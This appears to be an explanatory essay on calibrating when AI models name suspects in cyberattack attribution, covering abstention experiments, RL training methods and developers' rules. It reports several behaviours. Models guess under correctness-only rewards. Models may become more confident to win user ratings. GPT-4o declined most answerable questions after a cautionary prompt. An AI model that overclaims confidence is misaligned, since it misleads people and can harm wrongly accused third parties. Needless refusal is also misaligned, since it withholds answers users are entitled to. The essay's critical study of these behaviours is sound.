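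In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for declining, which in effect told them how confident they should be before answering. All four declined more often as the credit rose, but at confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would still have scored better by declining every question. If the same holds for attribution, telling a model to name a small firm only when it is 90% sure won't ensure that nine out of ten such accusations are correct.

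The researchers found that it helped to have each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. For attribution, this check would catch names that a model picks almost at random, but not a false flag.

### Training a model to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the developer's software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model learns to guess. Kirichenko and colleagues saw signs of this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made it worse.

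Developers can penalise wrong answers during training, but models have had difficulty learning from this. A 99% threshold requires a 99-point penalty for a wrong answer if a correct one earns one point, so a few errors can dominate the training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method called RLEC, which limits the size of the rewards without changing when the model should answer. One way to do this is to award 1 − *t* for a correct answer and deduct *t* for a wrong one, which keeps the threshold at *t* and every reward or penalty to at most one point. A model trained with RLEC is given the required confidence in its prompt, and its average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose as that requirement rose. One model could therefore use a low threshold for hacker groups and a high one for small firms.

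Another method, CARE, described in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains the confidence scores themselves. It compares scores across a set of questions and rewards those that let the model answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors within a limit the user chooses. It also rewards finer distinctions between scores, because models tend to use only a few round numbers.

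A developer who cares about each accused firm needs a confidence threshold for every accusation as well as a limit on the overall error rate. Suppose a model accuses 100 firms, with a 99% chance of being right about each of 90 firms and a 60% chance for each of the other ten. On average, about five accusations will be wrong, which meets a 5% limit, but four of those five will be among the ten weak cases.

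All these methods need questions with known answers, and for attribution the recorded answer is often only a security company's opinion. Developers should therefore start with cases that a court or a confession has settled, and make two versions of each. For Olympic Destroyer, one version would include the analysis that exposed the forged header, and the other would omit it. Developers would reward the model for naming Sandworm in the first version and for declining in the second. They would have to disguise the malware and the victims so that the model could not answer from memory.

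The training should also distinguish between kinds of declining. The grading instructions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separate replies that a question is unanswerable for lack of information from other non-answers. A model that answers attribution questions similarly needs to distinguish questions that nobody can settle from those that others could settle but the assistant cannot.

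### What developers' rules leave open

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked on the article at OpenAI, the December 2025 version gives only a "vague ranking", in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. This ranking can't set a confidence threshold for answering because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A model could follow it and still name a suspect at 10% confidence or decline to name one at 95%.

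Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should weigh people's privacy against other values, such as access to information. The constitution relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. If Claude is 60% confident in an attribution, saying so would meet the standard for confidence, but it would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to give a name.

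Developers' tests come closer to setting a numerical threshold for answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, uses a "net score" that adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. This rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is reasonable for trivia, and perhaps for naming a hacker group, but much too low for accusing a small firm.

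A developer could fill the gap with an instruction such as this:

If a user asks who carried out a cyberattack, an AI assistant should name the most likely hacker group if its probability is above one in three, and state the probability. It should name a state only above 50%, and a small company only above 90%. It should not name a private person unless police or a court have formally named them and the user needs to know. If it names nobody, it should explain what evidence is missing and who might have it, unless finding the person could expose a whistleblower.

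The figures are debatable, but users and critics could see and dispute them. Given the results above, the developer would also have to check how often the names are right at each threshold, and raise the thresholds if the model is overconfident.

### When the costs fall on someone else

A wrong name mostly harms the accused, who isn't part of the conversation, while the person who asks gets most of the benefit of a correct one. Ordinary training may make this worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach models to sound more confident. A user might well give a high rating to an answer that confirms a suspicion about a colleague, who has no chance to rate it.

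Critics also object that nobody can put a figure on the harm of a ruined reputation, but the decision often doesn't require an exact one. An equivalent form of the rule is that naming is worthwhile only if the harm done by a wrong name, divided by the good done by a correct one, is below *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). For the former colleague, whom the style test gave a 9% chance of having written the letter, that limit is about one-tenth. Naming the colleague would be justified only if a false accusation did less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct one did good, which is hard to believe. For a 70% chance that Static Tundra attacked the Polish energy sites, the limit is about 2.3, and few people would think that sending a defender to check for the wrong group's methods does that much harm. An exact figure matters only when the ratio could plausibly be on either side of the limit, as with a 70%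 chance that a small firm took part.

A deeper objection is that the rule lets benefits to some people offset harm to others. If an assistant named 1,000 private people, each with a 90% chance of being guilty, about 100 of them would be innocent. If each false accusation is weighted as nine times as harmful as a correct one is beneficial, the rule counts the total harm and benefit as equal. The innocent people would have good reason to disagree, since none of them benefits from the other 900 accusations. This is a strong argument for not applying the calculation to private people at all, and for leaving accusations against them to bodies that must hear their side.

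When naming even the right person does harm, as with a whistleblower who wrote in good faith, *b* is negative, and declining is better than naming however likely the name is to be correct.

### Needless refusals

Training or instructing a model to be careful can also make it decline questions it could have answered. Kumaran and colleagues first gave GPT-4o, an older model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and it got 63.7% right. They then added that option and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". With these changes, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 30.0% right.

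The careful version of GPT-4o also made fewer errors than the version that always answered, 13.4% instead of 36.3%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 34 fewer correct answers and about 23 fewer wrong ones. Caution is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For a small firm where that ratio is nine to one, the careful version would be much better, but for the wind farm's operator it would be worse.

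Telling a model to be careful about attribution in general could make it refuse to report even well-documented facts, such as the US charges over the 2018 Olympic cyberattack. This is a reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of suspects instead. Developers can check for needless refusals by including settled questions in their tests and counting these refusals alongside false accusations, so that a model that declines everything does badly on half of the test.

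AbstentionBench suggests that reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other much, since its system prompt made models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. The prompt described specific situations where a definite answer would be wrong, while GPT-4o's instructions were mostly a general warning. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results, but a developer could easily test both kinds of instruction on attribution questions.
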